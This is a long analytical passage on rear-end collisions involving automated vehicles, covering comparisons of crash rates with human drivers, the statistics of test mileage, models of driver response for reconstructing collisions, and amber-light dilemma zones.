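The figures for human drivers came from the Second Strategic Highway Research Program, which recorded more than 3,500 people driving their own cars between 2012 and 2014. Young and old drivers were over-represented, so Goodall reweighted the data to match the ages of American licence holders. The reweighted rate was 3.6 hits from behind per million miles, with an interval of 3.0 to 4.3.

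Teoh and Kidd (2017) had found a similar pattern for Google's cars alone, using the same recordings without the age weights. Other vehicles struck Google's cars from behind 7.1 times per million miles, compared with 2.7 for human drivers. But the cars' total crash rate was about a third of the human rate, at 9.7 crashes per million miles compared with 27.6.

A national average is a poor comparison for cars driven mostly on busy streets, so Goodall separated the human data by surroundings, which reviewers had classified from the video. Goodall estimated the mileage on each kind of road from random samples of ordinary driving, assigning, for example, 20% of the miles to rural roads if 20% of the samples showed them.

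| Fleet or drivers | Hits from behind per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All AVs in California | 17.2 | 14.2–20.7 |
| Human drivers, all roads | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
| Cruise, mostly downtown San Francisco | 43.6 | 33.5–56.0 |
| Human drivers, urban | 6.6 | 2.0–16.0 |
| Waymo, mostly suburban Mountain View | 10.4 | 7.5–14.0 |
| Human drivers, business and industrial | 7.6 | 6.1–9.4 |

On comparable roads, the gap between Waymo's rate and the human rate nearly disappears. Waymo's rate of 10.4 is above the human interval's upper limit of 9.4, not inside the interval as Goodall writes, but the two intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance. Cruise's rate is far above the human rate on urban streets, but that human rate comes from only about five collisions, and Goodall doubts that those streets were as crowded as downtown San Francisco.

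Excluding collisions in which the safety driver had just taken over lowers Cruise's figure from 43.6 to 33.1 but barely changes Waymo's. Goodall had counted these collisions as autonomous because the AV had often been standing still from the handover until the impact.

### Stopped or moving

Much of the AVs' excess came from collisions that happened while the AV was stopped. Drivers hit stopped AVs 8.9 times per million miles, against 1.8 for human-driven cars on business and industrial roads. For moving vehicles the rates were 8.4 and 6.5, a difference that chance could explain. Goodall concluded that if AVs' behaviour contributes to these collisions, when and where they stop is a more likely cause than how hard they brake.

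The figures for human-driven vehicles are slightly unreliable, because the stopped and moving rates for business roads add up to 8.3, not the total of 7.6. An error of that size would not remove the fivefold difference between stopped AVs and stopped human-driven vehicles. The bigger problem is that the stopped group includes AVs that had only just stopped, so it may hide some of the effect of hard braking.

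Pooling the companies also hides a contrast between them. The AV was stopped in 37 of Waymo's 47 collisions but in only 20 of Cruise's 67. Applying those shares to the two companies' rates gives approximately:

- for Waymo, 8.2 hits per million miles while stopped and 2.2 while moving
- for Cruise, 13 while stopped and 31 while moving

Waymo's data fit Goodall's explanation very well, since drivers hit its moving cars less often than they hit moving human-driven cars on business roads. Cruise's data don't fit, because most of its collisions happened while the AV was moving, at a rate well above the urban figure of 6.9 for human-driven cars. Dense traffic or abrupt braking may explain Cruise's high rate, but the rates don't show which. The pooled result is therefore not a reason to ignore braking.

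### The driverless result

To make the AV and human data comparable, Goodall had looked for human data that included minor crashes, whereas Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes from the AV data. They took the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, merged duplicates, and dropped incidents on private property, under manual control or without a real collision, which left 736 crashes. Three researchers then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, disregarding the cost of the sensors and the company name on the car, and at least two had to agree. Including doubtful cases, 159 crashes (22%) met this standard.

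Of those, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles. The researchers compared these with police-reported crashes of human drivers in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, excluding freeways, where the driverless Waymos did not yet operate. Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers.

In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, other drivers hit Waymos from behind 13 times, compared with about 22 expected at the human rate. That is 0.26 collisions per million miles, 40% below the rate of 0.43 for human drivers. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.35 to 1.03. Because it includes 1, the data don't rule out that drivers hit Waymos as often as they hit anyone else. Waymos ran into the car ahead twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. The interval for that ratio, 0.02 to 0.37, is well below 1, so chance is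 unlikely to explain the difference.

Some of the study's choices probably make Waymo look worse than it should. The study counts any Waymo crash that people might reasonably have reported, but only the human-driver crashes that people did report. The human mileage also covers whole urban areas, and Goodall's figures suggest that hits from behind are less common outside business districts. However, the researchers had to judge severity from company narratives that often gave little more detail than "minor damage".

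Waymo's own results cover more miles. In the journal article *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% rarer than for human drivers, and several other crash types were also significantly rarer. They did not list front-to-rear crashes among the types with significant reductions, but they found no type in which Waymo did significantly worse.

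By June 2026, Waymo's driverless mileage had reached 271.3 million, and the reduction in front-to-rear crashes compared with human drivers had become statistically significant. Waymo reports on its data page 88 front-to-rear crashes with an injury, 48% fewer than the 169 expected for human drivers over the same distance. It also reports 34 front-to-rear crashes in which an air bag deployed, 41% fewer than the expected 57. These reductions are among the smallest on the page, which shows an 82% reduction in injury crashes overall.

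These figures also combine two different events, a Waymo hitting the car ahead and another driver hitting a Waymo, which a rough calculation can separate. In human traffic, each two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking and one struck vehicle, so human drivers would be expected to be hit from behind in about 85 of the 169 crashes. If Waymo's 88 crashes divide in the same proportion as the IIHS crashes, 13 struck to 2 striking, Waymos were hit from behind in about 76. That is only 10% below the human figure, a difference chance could easily produce. For air-bag crashes, the same method gives 29 or 30 hits from behind against an expected 28 or 29.

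Nearly all of Waymo's advantage in front-to-rear crashes seems to come from its cars not hitting the vehicles ahead. Other drivers appear to hit Waymo's cars from behind in injury crashes about as often as they hit human-driven cars. This is consistent with the IIHS result, whose interval ranges from a large reduction to none.

Waymo's figures count every collision with a stopped Waymo, so Waymo says on its page that they include the risk of its cars stopping unexpectedly. But the comparison leaves out crashes in which nobody touched the Waymo, such as when the first driver behind it stops in time and the second driver hits the first.

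### Why the trial and driverless results differ

Severity explains a large part of the difference. The AV was stopped in 429 of the 736 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, and only 61 of those 429 (14%) were serious enough to count in the IIHS comparison. The other 368 were low-speed bumps, the kind of crash in which Goodall found the largest excess. An AV could be hit this way much more often than a human driver and still do well in the IIHS comparison. There is also no good human benchmark for the mildest contacts. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph, and Waymo says a comparable human figure cannot yet be estimated with much certainty.

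Severity probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Teoh and colleagues' data also include the minor crashes they set aside, which were reported when the federal threshold was about as low as California's. Driverless Waymos had 372 crashes of all types and severities in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. In the trials, Waymo's vehicles were hit from behind 10.4 times per million miles. Even if all 372 crashes had been hits from behind, the rate of such hits would have been more than a quarter lower than in the trials.

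The true fall was probably larger. Across all companies, 36% of the 736 crashes were front-to-rear. If driverless Waymos had the same share, they had about 2.7 front-to-rear crashes per million miles, which would be below even the 3.6 that Goodall found for human drivers on all roads. The comparison is rough because the human data are a decade older and come from other places, but it suggests that minor collisions became rarer too.

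Possible reasons include better driving and a change of streets. Waymo's trial collisions clustered around Mountain View, while more than half of the driverless miles in the IIHS study were in and around Phoenix. Cruise accounted for more than half of the collisions in Goodall's data, but the IIHS rates leave it out because it published no usable driverless mileage. Safety drivers were aboard in all or nearly all of Goodall's cases and in none of the cases behind the IIHS rates. Goodall saw no clear trend in the yearly rates up to 2019, so any improvement in the cars' driving either came later or was hidden by a move to harder streets.

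None of these studies repeats Goodall's comparison for driverless vehicles, with minor collisions counted for both driverless and human-driven vehicles on matching roads. Until one does, the fairest reading is that automated vehicles in the trial era were hit from behind in minor collisions more often than human-driven ones, and that this gap has probably shrunk for Waymo. Nobody can say whether it has also shrunk for other companies' driverless cars.

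### Estimating exposure without mileage

Quasi-induced exposure is a method meant to compare crash rates when mileage data are missing. It treats the vehicles that other drivers run into as a random sample of traffic. If a group of drivers makes up 5% of the struck vehicles but 10% of the striking ones, researchers using this method infer that the group strikes others twice as often as expected from its share of the driving.

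Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared federal reports from all AV operators for 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes involving human drivers. Among rear-end crashes that caused a clear injury, an air-bag deployment or a tow, the ratio of striking to struck vehicles was 0.121 for driverless AVs (interval 0.05 to 0.23) and 1.000 for human drivers. The driverless AVs were therefore hit from behind about eight times for every time they hit the car ahead. The ratio was 0.143 without Waymo, but so few crashes remained that the interval ran from 0 to 0.45.

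The ratio comes from the reports' coded fields for the area of contact. Jang also used a language model to read the narratives, but it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the damage showed that the AV had done the striking, because it tended to follow the company's wording.

The method assumes that an AV's way of driving doesn't affect how often others run into it, which is the very point in dispute. Suppose other drivers strike AVs h times as often per mile as they strike human-driven cars, and AVs strike others s times as often as human drivers do. The observed ratio is then s divided by h, so

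s = 0.121 × h

Goodall's and the IIHS rates supply some values of h to try.

| How often others hit AVs, relative to human-driven cars (h) | How often AVs hit others, relative to human drivers (s) |
|---|---|
| 0.60, from Teoh and colleagues | 0.07 |
| 1, as the method assumes | 0.12 |
| 2.3, from Goodall on business roads | 0.27 |
| 4.8, from Goodall on all roads | 0.58 |

In every row, AVs strike others less often than human drivers do, and h would have to exceed 8 to reverse that. Jang's conclusion that AVs seldom run into the car ahead is therefore well supported, but the size of their advantage is uncertain. The ratio can't show whether AVs attract more hits from behind, because it could be low if AVs rarely strike others, are often hit from behind, or both.

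Jang recognised this problem and looked for signs of it. In several other types of crash, AVs were stationary at impact far more often than human-driven vehicles in the same position (65% against 6% in same-direction sideswipes, for example). In rear-end crashes, AVs were stationary less often (52% against 65%), and Jang concluded that the data did not show the bias in those crashes. This check could detect AVs that stand still in unusual places, but it would miss abrupt braking, which is Jang's example of a driving style that could cause the bias. A driver who runs into a braking AV often hits it before it has stopped, which would lower the stationary share.

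The share of struck AVs that had stopped was almost the same in the trials (51%) and in Jang's data (52%). But only 18% of the struck human drivers in Goodall's recordings had stopped, compared with 65% in Jang's police-reported crashes. Differences in severity or coding could explain the gap between the human figures. If the true figure for minor crashes is closer to Jang's, Goodall's estimate of how much more often AVs are hit while stopped than human drivers would be much too high, and there would be less reason to blame the timing and place of AVs' stops.

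Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) used a method that does not require mileage data. According to Jang's summary, they compared 2,100 accidents involving AVs or vehicles with driver assistance to 35,113 accidents involving human-driven vehicles, matched by circumstances. Accidents were less likely for the automated group in most situations, but 1.98 times as likely in turns and 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk. The turning result fits the hesitation that other researchers found in crash narratives, but it covers every kind of collision and combines AVs with cars driven by humans using driver assistance. Because both groups consist entirely of accidents, a fleet that drives more at dusk could also appear more dangerous at that time. The study is more useful for identifying situations to investigate than for estimating how often AVs are hit from behind.

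### How many miles a test needs

If a company changes how its AVs stop, and they are then hit from behind 30% less often than human drivers, the miles it must drive to demonstrate this depend mainly on how common such collisions are. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) notes that, in general, differences in minor events take fewer miles to establish because those events are more common, and that larger differences also take fewer miles.

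Let r be the AV's rate divided by the human rate, here 0.7, and let E be the number of collisions human drivers would have over the test distance. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 95% level, the normal approximation to the Poisson distribution gives

E = ((1.96 + 0.84√r) / (1 − r))² = ((1.96 + 0.70) / 0.3)² ≈ 79

The company must therefore drive far enough that human drivers would be expected to have 79 such collisions and its own vehicles about 55. That distance, in millions of miles, is 79 divided by the human rate per million miles. The last column of the table uses Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026, when its driverless total rose by about 100 million miles from the 170.7 million it reported for the end of 2025.

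| Hits from behind | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed | Time at Waymo's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any severity, business roads (Goodall) | 7.6 | 10 million | Under 3 weeks |
| Police-reported (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.43 | 180 million | 11 months |
| With an injury (half of Waymo's front-to-rear benchmark) | 0.31 | 250 million | 15 months |
| With an air bag deployed (half of Waymo's front-to-rear benchmark) | 0.105 | 750 million | Nearly 4 years |

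The formula assumes that the human rate is known exactly. That is reasonable for police data covering billions of miles, but Goodall's figure for business roads is based on only about 93 collisions. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the first requirement from 10 million miles to more than 30 million, which Waymo would still drive in about two months.

The same calculation explains why the IIHS result was not statistically significant. Detecting a 40% reduction requires 43 expected collisions, or roughly 100 million miles at the police-reported rate, and Waymo had driven only half that distance.

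A company will have changed its software many times before it has driven 750 million miles, so its figure for serious crashes would be an average across several versions. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular change to stopping behaviour worked has to rely on minor collisions and hope that serious ones follow the same pattern. The federal damage threshold of 2025 makes this harder because fewer minor collisions are reported, although Teoh and colleagues welcomed it because researchers have far fewer trivial reports to read.

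## Reconstructing a collision: why the following driver did not stop

Crash rates can show that drivers hit AVs from behind unusually often, but not why a particular driver failed to stop. To find that out, an investigator has to work out where both cars were, how fast they were going and when each began to brake. Davis (2006) explains in *A Case Control Study of Speed and Crash Risk* that investigators who do this treat a single crash as the outcome of a deterministic mechanism, so any uncertainty about how it happened comes only from a lack of information.

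### The stopping condition

According to Davis, a driver approaching a fixed point can stop in time if the distance available is greater than the distance covered while responding plus the distance covered while braking. When the obstacle is another moving car, that car's stopping distance adds to the distance available.

Suppose an AV and the car behind it are both travelling at speed v, and the AV brakes at a constant rate a. The follower carries on at v for a response time T, then brakes at a constant rate f. The distance between the bumpers at the start is v multiplied by the time gap G. The follower stops behind the AV if

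vT + v²/2f ≤ vG + v²/2a

Dividing by v and rearranging gives

G ≥ T + (v/2)(1/f − 1/a)

If both cars brake equally hard, the last term is zero, and the time gap only has to match the response time, whatever the speed. If the AV brakes harder than the follower, the follower needs a longer gap, and the extra amount grows with speed.

The condition compares only the places where the two cars come to rest. That is enough if the AV stops first, because the distance between them then shrinks until the end. But a follower who brakes harder than the AV may stop first, which happens when T + v/f is less than v/a. The cars are then closest while both are still moving, at the moment their speeds match, and they could touch there even if their resting places would have been well apart. To prevent this, the distance between the bumpers at the start must be at least

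afT² / 2(f − a)

Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety*, also treat collisions between moving cars separately from collisions with a leader that has stopped, because the impact speeds differ. They simulated queues as well as pairs of cars. A driver who can't see past the car in front starts to respond only when that car brakes, so the delays add up and the collision may happen further back in the queue.

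### How long drivers take to respond

The best-known response times come from a review that Marc Green published in 2000. His later online summary, *Driver Reaction Time*, gives 0.7 seconds for a driver who expects to brake, 1.25 seconds for a common but unexpected signal, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and about 1.5 seconds for a real surprise, such as a car crossing the road. These times include 0.2 to 0.3 seconds for moving the foot to the brake pedal. Most studies measure only until the foot touches the pedal, although the brakes take roughly another 0.3 seconds to engage fully in an emergency.

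Researchers also disagree about whether to measure reaction time from when the hazard first comes into view or from when the driver first notices it. According to Visual Expert, the website that carries Green's article, Olson and Sivak (1986) took drivers back to the scene and asked where they had first seen an obstacle, which by then was no longer a surprise. Other researchers have tried to keep the test event unexpected. In *Brake Perception-Reaction Times of Older and Younger Drivers*, unsuspecting people drove their own cars on real roads, long enough to stop expecting anything unusual before the test event.

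Green now warns against treating any of these numbers as a standard value. Response time also has to be considered together with the braking that follows, since a driver can make up for a late start by braking harder. A slow response doesn't explain a crash until the investigator finds out why it was slow, for example because of poor visibility, impairment or a violated expectation.

### A stop at 30 mph

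At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, a time gap of 1.5 seconds puts 20 metres between the bumpers. The table below is based on Green's reaction times for an expected stop and a surprise. In each case the follower brakes firmly, at 5 metres per second squared, and the AV brakes either gently, at 3, or hard, at 7. The harder rate is close to what Green assumes for an emergency stop on a dry road.

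| AV's braking | Follower's response time | Time gap needed | Result with a 1.5-second gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.7 s (anticipated) | 0.14 s | Never closer than 18 m |
| Gentle | 1.5 s (surprised) | 0.63 s | Never closer than 12 m |
| Hard | 0.7 s (anticipated) | 1.08 s | Stops 5.6 m behind |
| Hard | 1.5 s (surprised) | 1.88 s | Hits the stopped AV at 16 mph |

Both results for gentle braking come from the check on moving cars, because the follower would stop earlier than the AV. For the anticipated stop, the simpler condition gives a required gap of minus 0.19 seconds, which is impossible. Including the time the brakes take to engage adds about 0.15 seconds to each response time, but every safe result stays safe.

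A crash occurs only when surprise and hard braking combine. Even if the following driver reacted in 1.25 seconds, Green's figure for ordinary brake lights, the car would hit the hard-braking AV at about 9 mph. A two-second gap would have prevented the collision, as would the AV braking more gently, at 4 metres per second squared. Both parties therefore contributed, unless the AV had to brake harder than that to avoid something ahead.

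Gentle braking by the AV helps because the follower can then brake harder than the AV and make up for starting late. A surprised follower who only matched the AV's braking would still need the full 1.5 seconds.

### A bump at walking pace

Many of the reported collisions happen at much lower speeds. Suppose an AV and the car behind it are moving off at a junction at 2 metres per second, with 3 metres between them. The time gap is again 1.5 seconds. The AV brakes gently and stops in one second, within one metre. The driver behind is looking sideways for a gap in the traffic and keeps rolling.

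The following driver has 4 metres to stop, which is the original 3-metre gap plus the metre the AV covered while stopping. At a constant 2 metres per second (4.5 mph), the driver's car hits the AV after 2 seconds.

A driver watching the AV would probably have avoided the collision. At such a low speed, a car braking at 5 metres per second squared stops in 0.4 metres, so the driver could start braking as late as 1.8 seconds after the AV did and still stop in time. A surprised driver who was looking ahead and responded in 1.5 seconds would stop with 0.6 metres to spare. A driver who looked sideways for the first second and then took another second to respond would hit the AV without slowing.

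This case fits the 3 to 5 mph collisions in the company reports. A car that has just moved off in a queue hasn't had room to go any faster, and if its driver doesn't brake, it hits the AV at that speed. The AV has been stationary for a full second before contact, so a report would describe it as stopped. This is consistent with Goodall's finding that much of the excess involved stopped AVs. Softer braking would help very little here, because doubling the AV's stopping distance would delay contact by only half a second.

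### Looming and glances

At 30 mph, even a driver who is looking ahead may not see at once that the AV is stopping. Green points out that people judge motion towards or away from them much less accurately than motion across their path, because the image on the retina changes less. Researchers call the growth of that image looming. The image's growth rate divided by its current size gives an estimate of urgency that the driver can see directly, and it roughly equals one divided by the seconds left before a collision at the current closing speed.

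Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times*, measured this urgency in recordings of car, truck and bus drivers who hit the vehicle ahead (116 crashes) or nearly did (241 near-crashes). Annotators marked where each driver was looking and measured the width of the lead vehicle in the video. To find when braking began, the researchers fitted a simple line to the following vehicle's acceleration. The line was level at first, sloped down as the driver pressed the pedal, then levelled off again. They took the first bend as the start of braking.

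Drivers typically began to brake less than a second after the urgency reached a certain threshold, and sooner when the urgency was higher. Markkula and colleagues concluded that a driver in an emergency reacts fairly quickly to looming that builds up after the brake lights come on, rather than slowly to the brake lights themselves.

The same reasoning applies to glances. A driver who brakes 2.5 seconds after the AV did may have spent two seconds looking elsewhere and only half a second responding to a car that was suddenly very close. The researchers excluded 11 recorded events in which the driver was still looking away at the moment of impact or greatest danger, because there was no response to measure. For 100 of the events, they had also required a speed above 15 km/h (9 mph), so their results are weaker evidence about bumps at walking pace.

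### Measuring a response from the first surprise

Johan Engström and other researchers at Waymo have built a model of response timing on this idea. As Dinparastdjadid and colleagues describe it, response time is measured from the first surprising evidence of a conflict, and the driver responds once enough such evidence has accumulated. Brake lights in the middle of a junction, after the AV has passed a green light, count as surprising evidence, but brake lights in front of a red signal don't, because the following driver expects them.

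To apply the model to rear-end conflicts, the researchers first write down what the follower expected, for example that a turning car would complete its turn. From video, they then mark the first sign that the expectation was wrong and the later moment when the lead car's image is growing by 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) per second. By that point the driver should be certain that the distance is closing. The time between the two is the ramp-up time R, and the predicted response time in seconds is

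T = 0.63 + 0.47R

The researchers fitted this line to 36 events, nearly all of them near-crashes, with drivers who were unimpaired and watching the road. The correlation was 0.55, so ramp-up time accounts for only about 30% of the variation between events. They then tried the formula on four driving-simulator experiments with average response times from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds. It explained 62% of the variation in those averages, and its largest error was 0.8 seconds. A fixed value of 1.25 seconds would have explained none of the variation, but four averages are a small test. Only four of the 36 events involved a car that braked while turning off the road, the manoeuvre most like an AV's hesitation in a turn.

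In the 30 mph example, if the AV is 1.8 metres wide and the follower's eyes are 2 metres behind the front bumper, the ramp-up time is about 1.2 seconds for hard braking and 2.1 seconds for gentle braking. The formula predicts response times of 1.2 and 1.6 seconds, respectively. The follower responds later to gentle braking because the evidence builds more slowly, but about 10 metres still remain between the cars. With hard braking, the follower responds sooner but collides with the AV at about 7 mph.

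Waymo (2022) uses the model to define a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", who never gets distracted or tired. The company created this driver to judge its own system, which avoided more collisions than NIEON in simulations of fatal crashes. An investigator could instead calculate whether NIEON, driving the car behind the AV, would have stopped.

### A model that also chooses the manoeuvre

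The response-timing formula predicts when a driver acts but not what the driver does. Schumann, Engström and colleagues simulated both in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025; final version in *Nature Communications*, 2026). Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to bring about the observations they expect and prefer.

The simulated driver sees the size of the car ahead and its looming, but can't detect looming below a threshold. From what it sees, it predicts many ways the other car might move, giving more weight to those that follow the rules of the road. At each step it scores how badly its current plan is likely to turn out, for example by leading to a crash. These scores add up as surprise. When the total reaches a limit, the driver drops the plan, samples a limited number of new ones and picks the one that best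 balances avoiding a crash against keeping its speed, staying in lane and not braking or steering harshly.

In one run, both cars were travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph) with a time gap of 1.5 seconds when the lead car braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise to change plans, and 0.2 to move its foot between the pedals, for a total of 1.4 seconds. At 25 metres per second with a one-second gap, the driver braked and steered around the lead car.

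Across 896 simulated rear-end conflicts, the model's response time rose with the time gap, much as human response times do in a pooled analysis of experiments. Schumann and colleagues had adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in this scenario and in one with an oncoming car, which weakens the agreement as evidence for the model. For gaps between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, the model's response time stayed at about one second. They know of no human data for gaps that short, which matter most when a queue moves off.

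Schumann and colleagues ran a better test with a scenario to which they had not adjusted the model. In a Canadian simulator experiment, a car turned right on red into the path of participants who had a green light. Because people came to anticipate the conflict, the researchers used only each participant's first encounter, 26 for each of two versions of the scenario. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones. But its times varied less than people's, and in one version about a tenth of the participants crashed without any visible reaction. The researchers suggest they may have been distracted, and the model doesn't represent distraction.

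They also removed parts of the model one at a time. Without the gradual accumulation of surprise, responses became far too fast in every scenario. Without the looming threshold, the simulated driver responded too early to a braking car at longer gaps. Removing the expectation that others follow the rules made little difference behind a braking car, but at the junction it let the simulated driver avoid nearly every crash. People seem to lose time there because they assume the other car will yield. The rear-end scenario did not include a similar assumption, such as expecting a car that has started to turn to finish turning, so the simulations did not measure how much one would delay a driver behind an AV.

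*Kinematics-dependent brake response in naturalistic rear-end emergencies emerges from cognitive behavior model* similarly compares another model, driveBOT, with recorded emergencies. Schumann and colleagues could not properly compare their own model with driveBOT because driveBOT's developers have disclosed too little about how it works.

### Telling an unexpected stop from an inattentive follower

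An investigator can use these tools to ask how surprising the AV's stop was and whether an attentive driver in the follower's place would have avoided the collision. For the degree of surprise, Dinparastdjadid and colleagues propose a measure they call residual information:

log(probability of the likeliest outcome / probability of what happened)

Unlike surprisal, this measure gives the most likely outcome a score of zero. For the driver in the earlier example, who put the chance of a stop at 5%, a stop scores 2.9. The prediction should use only what the following driver could see, because a stop that was predictable from the AV's own data may have surprised everyone else.

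The two answers together point to different explanations.

| | An attentive driver would have stopped | An attentive driver would have hit the AV |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable stop** | The follower was probably not watching | The follower was probably too close |
| **Surprising stop** | The follower was probably looking elsewhere, perhaps because the AV seemed to be leaving | The stop left too little time for the gap |

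The bump at walking pace belongs in the bottom left cell, which is the hardest to interpret. The driver had looked away from the AV partly because it was already moving, and because a driver joining traffic has to look for a gap. NIEON models a driver whose eyes are always on the conflict, so a comparison with it can't distinguish this driver from one who was reading a phone. Calling both drivers inattentive would hide the AV's contribution to the bump.

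To carry out the analysis, an investigator needs:

- the speed and position of both cars from several seconds before the AV braked
- the AV's deceleration and the moment its brake lights came on
- the moment the following car began to slow
- what the follower could see, including the signal, the queue and any crossing traffic
- where the follower was looking

Public reports contain almost none of this. The AV's sensors may have recorded much of it, since Waymo's vehicles can track the cars around them. It is harder to tell when the following driver pressed the brake pedal, but *Automated Brake Onset Detection in Naturalistic Driving Data* (Liu, Engström and Markkula) describes a way to find the start of braking in recordings that lack pedal data. Knowing where the driver was looking usually requires a camera inside the following car. Independent investigators would also need to check the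 response-timing model and the active-inference model, because Waymo employees helped to build both.

Even with good recordings, whether the follower could have stopped may depend on how hard the investigator assumes they could brake. In the 30 mph example with a hard-braking AV, a follower who brakes at 5 metres per second squared has to respond within 1.1 seconds to avoid a collision, while one who brakes at 7 has 1.5 seconds. Many attentive drivers would take between 1.1 and 1.5 seconds to respond, so an investigator should calculate the outcome for a range of plausible braking rates before deciding that the follower could have stopped.

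## Deciding whether to stop at an amber light

When a light turns amber, the driver in front has to decide whether to stop, and the driver behind has to predict that decision. If an AV responds faster than a person would, it can be closer to the line when the light changes and still stop comfortably. It may therefore make a lawful stop when the driver behind expects it to keep going.

### What amber requires

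In the UK, amber means stop. The Highway Code lets a driver continue only if the light turns amber after they have crossed the stop line, or when they are so close to it that stopping might cause a collision.

American rules vary by state. Cesme, Stevanovic and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Interval Pooled Fund Study*, a review for the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), sorted the state vehicle codes into three groups:

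- In 39 permissive states, a driver may enter the junction at any time during amber and may still be inside it when the light turns red.
- In ten partially restrictive states, a driver may enter on amber only if it is impossible to stop safely, but may still be inside on red.
- In West Virginia, the only fully restrictive state, a driver may enter on amber only if stopping is unsafe and the car can clear the junction before red.

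In a permissive state, an AV that could stop may still go. In the UK and the other 11 states, an AV must stop if it can do so safely, and because it responds faster than a person, it can do so more often. It is less clear whether a car close behind makes a stop legally unsafe.

### The dilemma zone

Some amber lights leave a driver with no good choice. Gazis, Herman and Maradudin (1960), in *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow*, analysed this problem at General Motors' research laboratories. Suppose a car is travelling at speed v when the light changes, and its driver takes t seconds to respond, then brakes comfortably at a constant rate a. To stop, the car needs a distance of

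vt + v²/2a

If the driver keeps going at the same speed, the car covers a distance of vY during an amber of Y seconds. To clear a junction of width W before red, a car of length L must be no further from the line than

vY − (W + L)

When the stopping distance is the longer of the two, a driver between them can neither stop comfortably nor clear the junction in time. That stretch is the dilemma zone. Setting the two distances equal and dividing by v gives the shortest amber that removes it:

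Y = t + v/2a + (W + L)/v

Liu, Herman and Gazis (1996) later showed that an amber set by this formula at the speed limit can eliminate the dilemma.

American engineers generally use the first two terms for the amber and the third for a short period afterwards when every direction has a red light. *Guidelines for Timing Yellow and Red Intervals at Signalized Intersections* (McGee, Moriarty and colleagues, 2011) recommends a response time of 1 second and braking of 10 feet per second squared (3.05 m/s²), which gives an amber of 3.6 seconds at 35 mph. That is long enough in a permissive state, where a car only has to reach the line before the light turns red.

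This amber would be too short under West Virginia's rule. At a junction 20 metres wide, the driver of a 5-metre car could clear the junction in time only from within 31 metres of it, but would need 56 metres to stop comfortably. Between those distances, the driver could do neither. Removing that zone would take an amber of 5.2 seconds.

In the UK, amber normally lasts three seconds whatever the speed. A car at 35 mph covers 47 metres in that time, so a driver between 47 and 56 metres from the stop line when the light turns amber has to brake harder than 3.05 m/s² or cross on red.

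### What human drivers do

Even when an amber is well timed, some drivers stop while others at the same distance go through. Engineers therefore also use "dilemma zone" for the stretch of road in which between 10% and 90% of drivers stop. McGee and colleagues measured it by filming 83 approaches to traffic lights in five states in 2009 and 2010. In each lane they recorded the last vehicle to go through and the first to stop, 7,482 vehicles in all. The table gives the share that stopped. The distances are for a car at 35 mph, and the last column is the braking an AV needs if it responds in 0.3 seconds.

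| Time to the stop line when amber appears | Distance at 35 mph | Human drivers who stopped | Braking an AV would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 31 m | 4.7% | 4.6 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 39 m | 7.9% | 3.6 m/s² |
| 3.0 s | 47 m | 17.7% | 2.9 m/s² |
| 3.5 s | 55 m | 37.6% | 2.4 m/s² |
| 4.0 s | 63 m | 56.4% | 2.1 m/s² |
| 4.5 s | 70 m | 73.8% | 1.9 m/s² |
| 5.0 s | 78 m | 86.9% | 1.7 m/s² |
| 5.5 s | 86 m | 93.1% | 1.5 m/s² |

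On a curve fitted to the data, the 10% point was 2.5 seconds and the 90% point was 5.2 seconds, and the car's speed barely changed either figure. The drivers who stopped took 1.00 seconds to respond on average and braked at 3.07 m/s², almost exactly the standard values.

The formula works less well for drivers who continue. At 35 mph, a driver four seconds from the line has room to stop comfortably, yet 44% of drivers four seconds away went on. With a 3.6-second amber, they would have crossed on red, although most of the lights in the study had ambers longer than four seconds. An older study that Cesme and colleagues review found that 95% of the drivers who went on reached the line within about 4.5 seconds, whatever their speed. Ambers calculated for slower roads may therefore be too short for the way people drive.

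Lengthening a short amber seems to help. FHWA credits appropriately timed ambers with cutting red-light running by 36% to 50% and all crashes by 8% to 14%. *Driver Response to the Amber Phase of Traffic Signals*, an early field study at five junctions, found no support for some engineers' worry that drivers will treat a long amber as extra green.

### The same light for an AV and a person

At 35 mph, a driver who responds in 1 second and brakes at 3.05 m/s² needs about 56 metres to stop. An AV that brakes at the same rate but responds in 0.3 seconds needs about 45 metres. The 0.3 seconds is assumed, not measured on any company's system.

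Suppose the AV is 50 metres from the line, or 3.2 seconds away, when the light changes. It can stop at the line by braking at 2.7 m/s², which is gentler than the average driver's braking in McGee and colleagues' study. A human driver in the same place would have to brake at 3.6 m/s², and only about a quarter of drivers would stop. If the AV kept going, it would cross the line with 0.4 seconds of a 3.6-second amber left, which is lawful in a permissive state.

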